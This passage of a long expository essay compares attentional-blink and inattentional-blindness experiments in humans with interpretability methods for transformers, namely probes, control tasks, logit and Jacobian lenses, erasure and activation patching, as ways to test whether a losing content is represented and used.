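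The rival is much easier to identify in the attentional blink. A stream of letters appears in one place, about ten a second, and the participant reports certain targets when it ends. *Visual attention* explains that looking for a single letter is trivial, even when each letter appears for only 10 milliseconds. But if the participant is looking for both a T and an X, and the X follows the T by 200 to 600 milliseconds, performance on the X drops sharply.

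The most common explanation of the attentional blink is that the brain extracts the features of many items in parallel, but has to pass them one at a time through a later stage that stores them and selects responses. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes how the second target is lost in this model. It arrives while the first still occupies the later stage, and while it waits, the next items in the stream can replace it. This waiting state is close to the preconscious buffer of workspace theory.

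*Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink* (Luck, Vogel and Shapiro, 1996) tested how far the brain processes the second target. The researchers used words and recorded the N400, a wave that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context. In an example the Open University gives from the same researchers' 1998 follow-up, the participant first sees a context word, such as "shoe", for one second. The second target in the stream is then either a related word, such as "foot", or an unrelated one. The N400 can differ between the two only if the brain has worked out what the target word means. Luck and colleagues found that it differed even when participants could not report the word.

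The follow-up compared trials on which people had to report both targets with those on which they had to report only the second. According to *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, the N400 was smaller when people had to report both targets, but the reduction was the same during the blink as outside it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the blink acts after perception.

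Later results limit this conclusion. In *Electrophysiological Evidence for Both Perceptual and Postperceptual Selection during the Attentional Blink*, the N400 to the second word disappeared completely during the blink when the first target was hard to perceive, but survived when it was easy. This suggests that how much of a losing content remains depends partly on how much work its rival requires. The experiment with visual scenes also found that the blink suppressed the N400. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared* adds that the first studies to find priming from missed words did not compare it with priming from seen words, so they show that some processing of meaning survives, but not that all of it does.

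The competition seems to be between the targets, rather than a general lapse in vision. *Neural dynamics of the attentional blink revealed by encoding orientation selectivity* used striped patches at random angles instead of words and estimated from brain recordings how much information the brain carried about each angle. The brain carried more information about targets when people reported them correctly than when they missed them. Information about the distractors in the stream was unaffected, whereas a general lapse should have affected that too.

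In 2005, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene examined how processing the first target affects the second. According to *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, the first target was one of two letter strings, OXXO or XOOX, and the second was a four-letter number word. Early responses in visual areas occurred whether or not people saw the word. Activity on seen and unseen trials diverged at around 270 milliseconds, the same time as in the masking experiment of Del Cul and colleagues. Ganguli reported at the time, in *Timing the path to perception*, that the sooner people became conscious of the first target, the more likely they were to see the second.

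We would expect this if the first target blocks the second until the brain has finished processing the first. But this is only a correlation, and alertness could explain it, since people may process both targets faster when more alert. Changing the instructions provides better evidence. When people no longer have to report the first target, the second becomes easy to see, even though the first is still in the stream.

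Two details do not fit a simple queue. People can often still report the second target if it comes immediately after the first, as *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* notes, even though the later stage should then be at its busiest. Perhaps the two targets enter together, in which case the stage is not strictly limited to one item. There are also several alternative theories of the blink, and in some of them the distractors that follow the first target contribute more to the blink than the target itself does. An experimenter who finds something that stops a content from entering may therefore not have found what took its place.

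### Seen and forgotten

In most experiments on inattentional blindness, researchers ask participants about the unexpected object only after it has gone. Participants who say they didn't see it may have seen it and forgotten, a possibility known as inattentional amnesia. This matters for a claim about competition, because a content that a person saw and then forgot had already gained access.

Asking people sooner is difficult because the question makes them expect something, and then they are no longer blind to it. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes how Emily Ward and Brian Scholl tried to get round this by making the same people miss several unexpected events. They told participants to report anything unexpected immediately, even while it was still on the screen, and many still failed to do so. Those participants would have had almost no time to forget the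 event.

The brain recordings also count against slow forgetting. If the non-noticers in the experiment by Pitts and colleagues had seen the squares and forgotten them by the end of the phase, their brains should have responded at 300 milliseconds, as the noticers' brains did, but they showed no such response. When the non-noticers later rated how confident they were that they had seen various patterns, they gave the square an average of 1.8 out of 5 and gave 2.8 to an X that had never appeared. These ratings show no sign of a lingering memory, although the researchers had partly selected these participants for low ratings of the square, which pulls its average down.

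A content that was never available for report did not gain access, even if people experienced the stimulus for an instant and lost it before they could report it. That possibility would matter to a theory of experience, but it does not affect the argument here.

### Noticing nothing and guessing right

The objection that people see more than they admit applies here as it does to masking. Nartker and colleagues tested it in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants. Each person completed one critical trial, answered the usual question about whether they had noticed anything, and then had to choose between two answers about the unexpected object's position, colour or shape.

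One trial says little about one person, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer. They measured sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the colour question, for example, H is the proportion of people who answered "red" when the line was red, and F is the proportion who answered "red" when it was blue. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. For position, they divided the result by √2 to allow for an easier kind of choice. The last column of the table covers only people who had said they noticed nothing.

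| Experiment | Unexpected object | Said they noticed nothing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 200 ms | 28.6% | Side 0.51 |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 200 ms | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 |
| 3 | Red line, 200 ms | 30.9% | Side 0.34, among those highly confident they had noticed nothing |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 s | 57.3% | Colour 0.82; shape 0.21; side 0.07 (not reliable) |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 s | 29.0% | Colour 0.12; shape 0.23; side 0.03 (not reliable) |

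In the first experiment, 63.6% of these people picked the correct side. The fourth experiment's large value for colour is probably inflated, because people who had been following one colour tended to guess the other. The fifth experiment removed this problem and had by far the largest sample, 2,339 people who had noticed nothing. Its effects are reliable but small. A d′ of 0.12 corresponds to choosing the right colour about 52% of the time, and 0.23 to choosing the right shape about 55% of the time.

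Nartker and colleagues also showed some participants no extra object at all, which let them measure how reluctant people were to say "yes":

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here H and F are the proportions who said they had noticed something when an object had and had not appeared. In the fifth experiment these were 71% and 7%, which gives a c of 0.45. A positive value indicates caution, but c would be similar if everyone answered frankly and a quarter of participants had seen nothing, since that would also produce many misses and few false alarms. The measure also can't be used to prove that evidence comes in degrees, because it assumes this.

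In objections that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer estimated how many people had answered correctly by more than luck and counted them as having noticed the object. This lowered the blindness rate from 28.6% to 20.9% in the first experiment and by only about 1.4 percentage points in the fifth, so most of the effect remained. Nartker and colleagues replied that the calculation assumes each person either saw the object or did not, whereas they think perception is graded. With one trial per person, pooled data cannot easily distinguish a few people who saw the object clearly from many who saw it faintly.

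The same reviewer questioned the result for people who were highly confident they had seen nothing. Of these 204 people, 18 were also highly confident about which side the line had been on, and 14 of the 18 were right. The reviewer thought they had misread the scale and that the effect would probably vanish without the 14. Nartker and colleagues answered that someone can be sure of having seen nothing and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They added that confident noticers had very rarely given the opposite odd combination of answers. Removing only the people who were right would bias the result. By a rough calculation, if all 18 are removed, about 57% of the remaining 186 were correct, which is close to the limit of what luck could plausibly produce.

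The other reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might be unconscious, as in masked priming. Nartker and colleagues accept that they might. They mainly claim that people retain some sensitivity to what they deny noticing, and only tentatively that this sensitivity is conscious. If the guesses are unconscious, workspace theory would predict this result for a preconscious stimulus. If people were faintly aware of the objects, at least some of the objects did not lose the competition outright.

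### Three features worth copying

A test for contents that lose a competition in a transformer should identify the rival. The attentional blink is a better model for such a test than inattentional blindness because its rival is a particular content, the first target, and experimenters can show that this target matters by telling people to ignore it. In inattentional blindness, the rival is a whole task, and it is less clear what, if anything, took the place of the unnoticed object.

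The stimulus should also stay the same whether or not people notice it. Pitts and colleagues showed the same squares at the same strength and for the same time in both cases, so a weak signal cannot explain why people missed them at first.

Finally, the content should gain access when its rival is removed or when attention moves to the content. People saw the squares after a few questions, and they see the second letter when they have no first letter to report. Nartker and colleagues left out a trial of this kind, and their reviewer objected that participants might not have seen the object even if they had looked for it. They replied that an orange shape on the screen for five seconds is hard to miss, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. With a transformer, adding a question or an instruction changes the stimulus as well as the competition, just as deleting a rival from the prompt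 does.

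## How to show that a content is present in a transformer

An experimenter can test whether a transformer's residual stream carries a content by training a linear probe to read it. Such probes are easy to train and often score highly, so most of the work is ruling out uninteresting reasons for a high score.

### Fitting a probe

The experimenter first chooses a set of contents and writes texts that differ in those contents and in as little else as possible. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", drawing the subject and object from 77 occupations and the verb from five options. Every sentence has the same structure, so its length and word order don't indicate which occupation is the subject.

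The experimenter then runs the model on the texts and records the residual stream at the layers and token positions of interest. Zhang and McCoy used the vector at the full stop, which earlier researchers had found to capture the content of the sentence before it. Finally, the experimenter fits the probe to some of the recordings. In the form given by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the probe estimates the probability of a content y from a recorded vector h as

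p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b).

Here h̄ is the average vector in the training data, W has one row of weights for each possible content, and b has one constant for each. Each row defines a direction in the residual stream, and a content's score depends on how far the vector extends in that direction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only W and b, not the model.

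The probe then has to work on items and wordings that were not in its training data. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) compares how Llama 3 8B represents country names with how it represents descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the model's attention heads, the names aligned more closely with descriptions of the same country than with descriptions of other countries. Other contents transfer less well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. They did badly on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions, so they had probably learned to detect something that only accompanies truth in simple sentences.

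Transfer matters especially for losing contents, because the experimenter has to train the probe on cases where the content is clearly present. For example, one could train a probe to distinguish passages about finance from passages about rivers, all without the word "bank", and then test it on the sentence about mooring a boat at the bank and on a copy with "shore" instead. A higher finance score for "bank" would suggest that the financial sense is present. A null result would be harder to interpret, since a losing content may be encoded differently from a winning one. In the experiment by Salti and colleagues, classifiers trained on seen lines did worse on unseen ones.

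### Random labels and random networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy might come from the probe itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has. For the control task, they gave each vocabulary word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

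| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

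Selectivity also depends on the network. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a good clue to the part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a network may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. Its probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity should therefore prompt further checks, but it does not show that the content is absent.

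The control has to match the shortcut that the probe might use, which need not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

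Shuffling labels across all the examples is a simpler check. It destroys any relation between the recordings and the labels, so if a probe still beats chance, there is likely a mistake, such as overlap between the training and test data.

A different kind of control keeps the real labels and replaces the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. It proposes training the same probe on B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

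p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, an early transformer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies at any layer. Random networks do well because they pass on information from the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has run. Another experiment in the same paper measured this directly by probing a small language model for the latitude and longitude of named places. Probes on the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes still explained 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers clearly improved on the random ones only towards the end of the network. The effect also appears in newer models. *The Signs Were Always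 There* (2026) reports a feature-detection score of 0.80 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for an untrained copy, where chance is 0.5.

These baselines matter for the financial sense of "bank". People often use the word in that sense, so its embedding may already contain information about finance, and a probe could detect that information many layers later even if the model had done nothing with it. The experimenter therefore needs to show that the probe's score at a middle layer exceeds what the embedding can explain.

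### Properties that the task does not need

Even a probe that passes these controls may find something irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in which it varied and keeping the relevant words in the probe's training and test sets separate.

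In one type of network, the probe identified the tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had been free to vary, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Much of this information came from word embeddings trained in advance on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense in ordinarily trained networks fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and whether tense had been useful in training still made almost no difference.

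They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately when the network was small. This may be because small networks have less room for irrelevant information. If so, large language models should hold a lot of it.

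None of these networks was a transformer. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a similar result for a transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello, though it is not a direct replication. In Othello, the state of some squares doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the state of these squares less well than that of squares that mattered, but better than chance.

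Rofin and colleagues trace this to two effects of training. First, attention may carry the information to a later position where it is useful, so training rewards the network for computing it early. Second, the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others where it doesn't help. In toy tasks, networks trained with both effects blocked represented the useless features least well. These effects would leave many unused contents in a transformer even if those contents never competed with each other.

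A high probe score also does not show that a content is important to the model. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes of a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores do not show which of the two matters more to the model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tracked language models through training and found that probe scores usually rose steadily, but for some contents, such as parts of speech, the share of the training loss's sensitivity that fell along the probe's directions peaked early and then declined. Only a test that changes the encoding can show whether the model uses it, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that the results of such tests need not track probe accuracy.

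### When the input can be reconstructed

If a network's activations preserve everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang point out. Transformers come close to this condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt. The method works from left to right, trying each possible next token and keeping the one that reproduces the observed state.

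In the loosest sense of "contain", the state at the end of a prompt contains everything that anyone could work out from the prompt. A probe complex enough to store a list of capitals could read "Paris" from a state in which the model had represented only "France". The same problem arises in finding faces in the activity of the primary visual cortex.

Researchers disagree about how expressive a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some favour the simplest possible probe, so that success is due to the representation, while others favour the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates how much information there is. For losing contents, the case for a linear probe seems stronger, because we want to know whether the model had already computed the content, and a linear probe has little capacity to compute it. Attention and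 the output head also read the residual stream through linear maps, so a linearly decodable content is in a form that other parts of the model could use.

However, a linear probe can miss contents. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear output head instead of the usual linear one. The network answered about 95% of the problems correctly, but in some runs a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20% right. Ordinary language models have a linear output head, but each layer also has nonlinear parts, which could use contents that no linear probe can find. If a linear probe fails, the experimenter should try a small nonlinear one, with a control task, before concluding that the content is absent.

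### Other positions, and too many probes

A probe reads one position at a time, but attention can draw on the current position and all earlier ones. If a model reads a list of countries and then a question about them, a probe at the question mark may fail to detect the third country, even though a later layer can still retrieve it from its position in the list.

Conversely, a content can stay at its own position and never be copied to a later one. A claim that a content is present should therefore specify the layer and position. A test for a losing content should cover at least the positions where it and its rival were introduced, and the position where the model begins to answer.

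Testing many layers and positions produces false positives. A model with 64 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens has 3,200 places to put a probe, and at the usual 5% threshold about 160 of them would pass by chance. The test against random networks does not easily solve this, because with 100 copies the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is far too large to be significant after correcting for 3,200 tests. A simpler solution is to choose the layer and position using one set of texts and run the test on another.

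### Reading through the model's own output

Two other instruments need no labelled examples, because they use the model's own output head. The logit lens applies the head to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where W_U is the output head's matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the vector. The result is a list of words ranked by probability. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, because their representations do not yet use the output's coordinates.

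The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that Dehaene and Naccache discussed, define it by asking how a tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′. To a first approximation, a matrix called the Jacobian gives the answer. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

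J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts.

The lens then reads a vector h at layer ℓ as

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a content into words with what it is doing with that content in that prompt. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared the two lenses at layer 36 of the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. On average, the logit lens gave the token the model wrote next a probability of 0.003, and the J-lens gave it 0.019.

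Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction associated with one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a small number of J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. They propose J-space as Claude's counterpart of the workspace. The limit on the number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary, and the basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express.

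### Why the J-lens can miss an idle content

Suppose that a model encodes a content along a direction c, so that its activation is h = r + αc, where α is the strength of the content and r is everything else. The J-lens multiplies this by J_ℓ and gets

J_ℓ h = J_ℓ r + α J_ℓ c.

If changes along c have no average effect on the final vectors, J_ℓ c is zero, and the lens gives the same reading whether the content is strong, weak or missing. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can still detect the content, because the probe's weights depend on how the activations vary with it, not on how the model uses them.

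Wang and Reid conclude that the J-lens cannot distinguish "not held" from "held but idle". Their premise, that content not currently influencing the next token contributes nothing to J, is too strong. J is an average that includes effects on later positions, so a content that the model will use several words later can contribute. The same matrix also applies to every prompt, so a content that has no effect in one prompt will still appear in the lens if its direction usually affects what the model writes. The argument covers only directions that have no average effect. These include directions whose effects cancel out across prompts, so the lens can also miss a content that the model is using.

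This narrower limitation still matters for losing contents. If they stay in the code of a specialised processor, as they do in the human theory, they may well lie along directions that have little average effect on words, so the J-lens would not detect them.

Wang and Reid base their conclusion partly on two experiments with Qwen3.6-27B and two smaller looped transformers, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, which pass each input through the same layers several times. In one experiment, they named a category and asked the model to bring to mind a concept that the prompt did not mention. The concept was no more readable through the lens than matched alternatives (the difference was at most 0.01 in all three models), and asking for it had no effect.

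In the other, Wang and Reid asked the models to hold lists of words in mind and counted how many of the words were readable in the middle layers at the commas. They counted in two ways, by the word's rank in the lens and by reconstructing the activation from J-lens vectors. The original study had found about 25 readable words.

| Model | Parameters | Words readable by rank | Words readable by reconstruction |
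|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The largest model has the lowest count, and changing the method at least doubles every figure, so Wang and Reid reasonably attribute these numbers to the limits of the lens rather than of the models' memory. But both experiments looked for the contents only with the lens, so neither shows that the contents were there. The models may never have represented the concept. They also did not need to keep the whole list at each comma, since attention could retrieve the words from where they first appeared. Showing that the lens missed something would require finding the words with a probe trained on the same activations.

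Showing that a content is present requires a probe. The J-lens is better suited to measuring access, because it estimates how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, which is close to what workspace theorists mean by reportable. A content that a probe detects but the J-lens does not may have lost an internal competition, or it may just be weak, since a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can detect signals too faint for the lens.

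One could check this by comparing prompts where the model reports the content with prompts where it does not, matched so that the probe's score is the same in both. The lens applies the same matrix to every prompt, so if it shows the content only when the model reports it, the difference must come from a part of the activation that the probe does not measure. We would expect this if the model had made a second copy of the content in a form it can put into words.

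## How to show that a content is not used

If an experimenter intervenes on a decodable content and the outputs stay the same, the content may be inert. But the intervention may also have failed to remove the content, or had effects that the experimenter did not measure.

### Erasure, swaps and patches

Erasure removes the part of an activation that encodes a content. If a probe reads the content along a direction ŵ of length 1, erasure turns the activation h into

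h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

The product h · ŵ measures how far h extends along ŵ, so h′ does not extend along it at all, and everything at right angles to ŵ stays as it was. Many contents occupy several directions, in which case the experimenter uses

h′ = h − αPh,

where the matrix P picks out the part of h that lies in the space spanned by those directions, and α sets the strength, with 1 for full removal.

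Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property of words by erasing that property from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from the activations, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until one did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Because erasing any directions destroys some information, they also erased the same number of random directions as a control. Without erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

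| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
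| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing them did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered, because erasing it did far more damage than random removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but the evidence is weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random removal did nearly as much damage.

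A swap replaces the encoding of one content with that of another. For example, one could change "France" to "Italy" in the activations and check whether the model now names Rome as the capital. A swap can reveal a use that erasure misses. If a model defaults to "Paris" when no country is encoded, erasing "France" will not change its answer, but swapping in "Italy" will. Erasure also sets the activation's component along ŵ to zero, which does not necessarily mean the content is absent. If "France" sits at 2 on this scale and "Italy" at 4, an activation at zero is still closer to "France".

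Activation patching takes the replacement from a real run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with two prompts about the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The experimenter saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carries information the answer depends on. One can replace a whole vector, or only its extent along a direction v of length 1. With a for the saved activation and b for the one it goes into, the result is

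b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v.

Patching in a whole vector from another prompt's run does not require a probe, so it also tests contents that no linear probe can find. If the patch does not change the output, then the difference between the two vectors does not affect the output while the rest of the run stays the same. Patching cannot test contents that the two prompts share.

### Four studies of decodable signals

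The clearest example of a decodable but unused content comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give a single digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counted from zero at the right, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

which means dividing N by B^D, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. For instance, 100 in base 7 is 202, so the digit at position 1 is 0. The networks got 99.83% of new problems right. At the token for D, a linear probe could read the quotient N / B^D almost perfectly (it explained 96% of the variation), which suggests that the networks work through the formula step by step.

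Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions fetched from the token for D with what those positions would have fetched in a run on a different problem. If the answer positions were using the quotient, a replacement from a problem with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other problem differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers changed to match it. The intervention was evidently strong enough to change answers, so the null results for N and B are convincing. However, these results cover only this route, and Darade and Thorat do not work out how the answer positions combine N, B and D. The quotient was also highly decodable in untrained networks, so much of the signal may be a by-product of the architecture.

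Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that had learned to count black shapes. A vision transformer processes patches of an image instead of words, and this one made its prediction from an extra token that collects information from the whole image. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape gave the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet the same replacement could change the model's answer from one shape to two.

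The null result in the final layers would be expected even if the count had no competitor, because nothing can carry information from a patch to the extra token after the last attention step. Before that step, patches of empty background also encoded the count, so replacing one shape's activation left many copies in place. Experiments on language models should similarly avoid testing earlier positions after the last attention step.

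The third study gives evidence both for and against use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model must match the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could partly read the depth of nesting (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67) and the distance between brackets in the nested structure (0.35). Erasing depth had little or no effect. Erasing the two main directions for distance did not change accuracy, whereas erasing two random directions cut it by 0.20. But blocking attention to the bracket that needed closing cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

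This seems to show that the model uses attention to the right bracket but not depth or distance. However, when the researchers also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Sharma and colleagues accept that attention probably uses the decodable information. They had trained their probes on the output of the last layer, and if they also did the first erasure there, it came too late to affect attention.

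*Decodability is Not Causality* examines the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. They broke down the direction of a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed set. They then erased 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

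| What they erased | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features that are aligned with the probe and that the output is sensitive to | 12.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score in practice | 17.6% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

Features that line up with a probe are thus a poor guide to what drives the answer, partly because some are rarely active. But the content is still used, since erasing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, and even the most closely aligned features had several times the effect of random ones. The study covers one layer of one model.

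### When a used content looks unused

A network may encode the same content twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a toy example in which an activation has two coordinates that both hold the content y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Erasing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but if the network reads the second coordinate, its output does not change.

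Training a new probe on the erased activations can show whether the content is still decodable. When Jiang did this in small sequence models, including transformers, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The same problem occurs in larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), erasing the directions that encode a text's language could make the original probe fail, but retrained probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

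Joint erasure, which removes all the encodings that linear probes can find, can reverse the conclusion that a content is not used. In one pretrained model, erasing a single direction reduced Jiang's measure of accuracy by only 0.02%, while joint erasure removed almost all of it. In the two main pretrained models, joint erasure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Nonlinear encodings could still survive joint erasure, and so could copies at other positions. For example, if the financial sense of "bank" has already spread to later words, an experimenter has to erase it there too.

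Sometimes the probe detects something that merely accompanies the content. Suppose the training texts about France all mention euros and the others do not. A probe for "France" may learn to detect euros instead, in which case erasing its direction will not stop the model from naming Paris. Training the probe on texts in which the two vary independently solves this problem.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) finds the direction from the model's own output instead of a probe. To turn "is" into "are", the method shifts the activation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to that of "is". This controls the output efficiently, but it would be a poor test of whether the model uses a content. The method chooses the direction for its effect on the output, so the direction would have that effect even if the model's activations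 never normally varied along it.

Another part of the network may compensate for the erasure. Suppose component A writes 1 to the residual stream, and a later component B adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 1. Normally B adds nothing. If an experimenter removes A's contribution, B adds 1 and the total does not change, even though A supplied all of it before. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation when they removed attention layers from language models. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups.

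One can expose a backup by clamping it, which means holding its output at the value from the unaltered run. With B clamped to 0, removing A brings the total down to 0. Clamping every later component would also block the ordinary routes by which later layers use a content, leaving only its direct effect on the output head. It is better to clamp suspected backups individually or disable them together. In a version of the bracket study that used sentences, blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced three of four networks to chance at matching the verb to it. The fourth network also used the first layer to find the subject, and it failed only when the researchers blocked that attention in both layers.

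An intervention can also have effects that the experimenter does not measure. Erasing "France" should not change a model's answer to a question about the colour of a car, but it may change its answer about the currency. Elazar and colleagues found no effect of erasing phrase boundaries when BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, erasing the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for random removal. The differences are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries to predict hidden words.

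Counting changed answers is a coarse measure. If the right answer is 33 times as likely as the wrong one, halving the log-odds still leaves it about six times as likely, so the model gives the same answer. The experimenter should therefore measure probabilities as well.

Finally, the intervention may be too weak. Suppose a later unit responds whenever the activation exceeds 1 along some direction, and its current value there is 4. Halving this to 2 will not change what the unit does. Even full erasure may remove very little if most of the probe's weight is on coordinates that hardly vary. Jiang recommends comparing how much of the activation lies along the probe's direction with how much lies along random directions. In one pretrained model the two amounts were about the same, so erasing the probe's direction could not have shown much.

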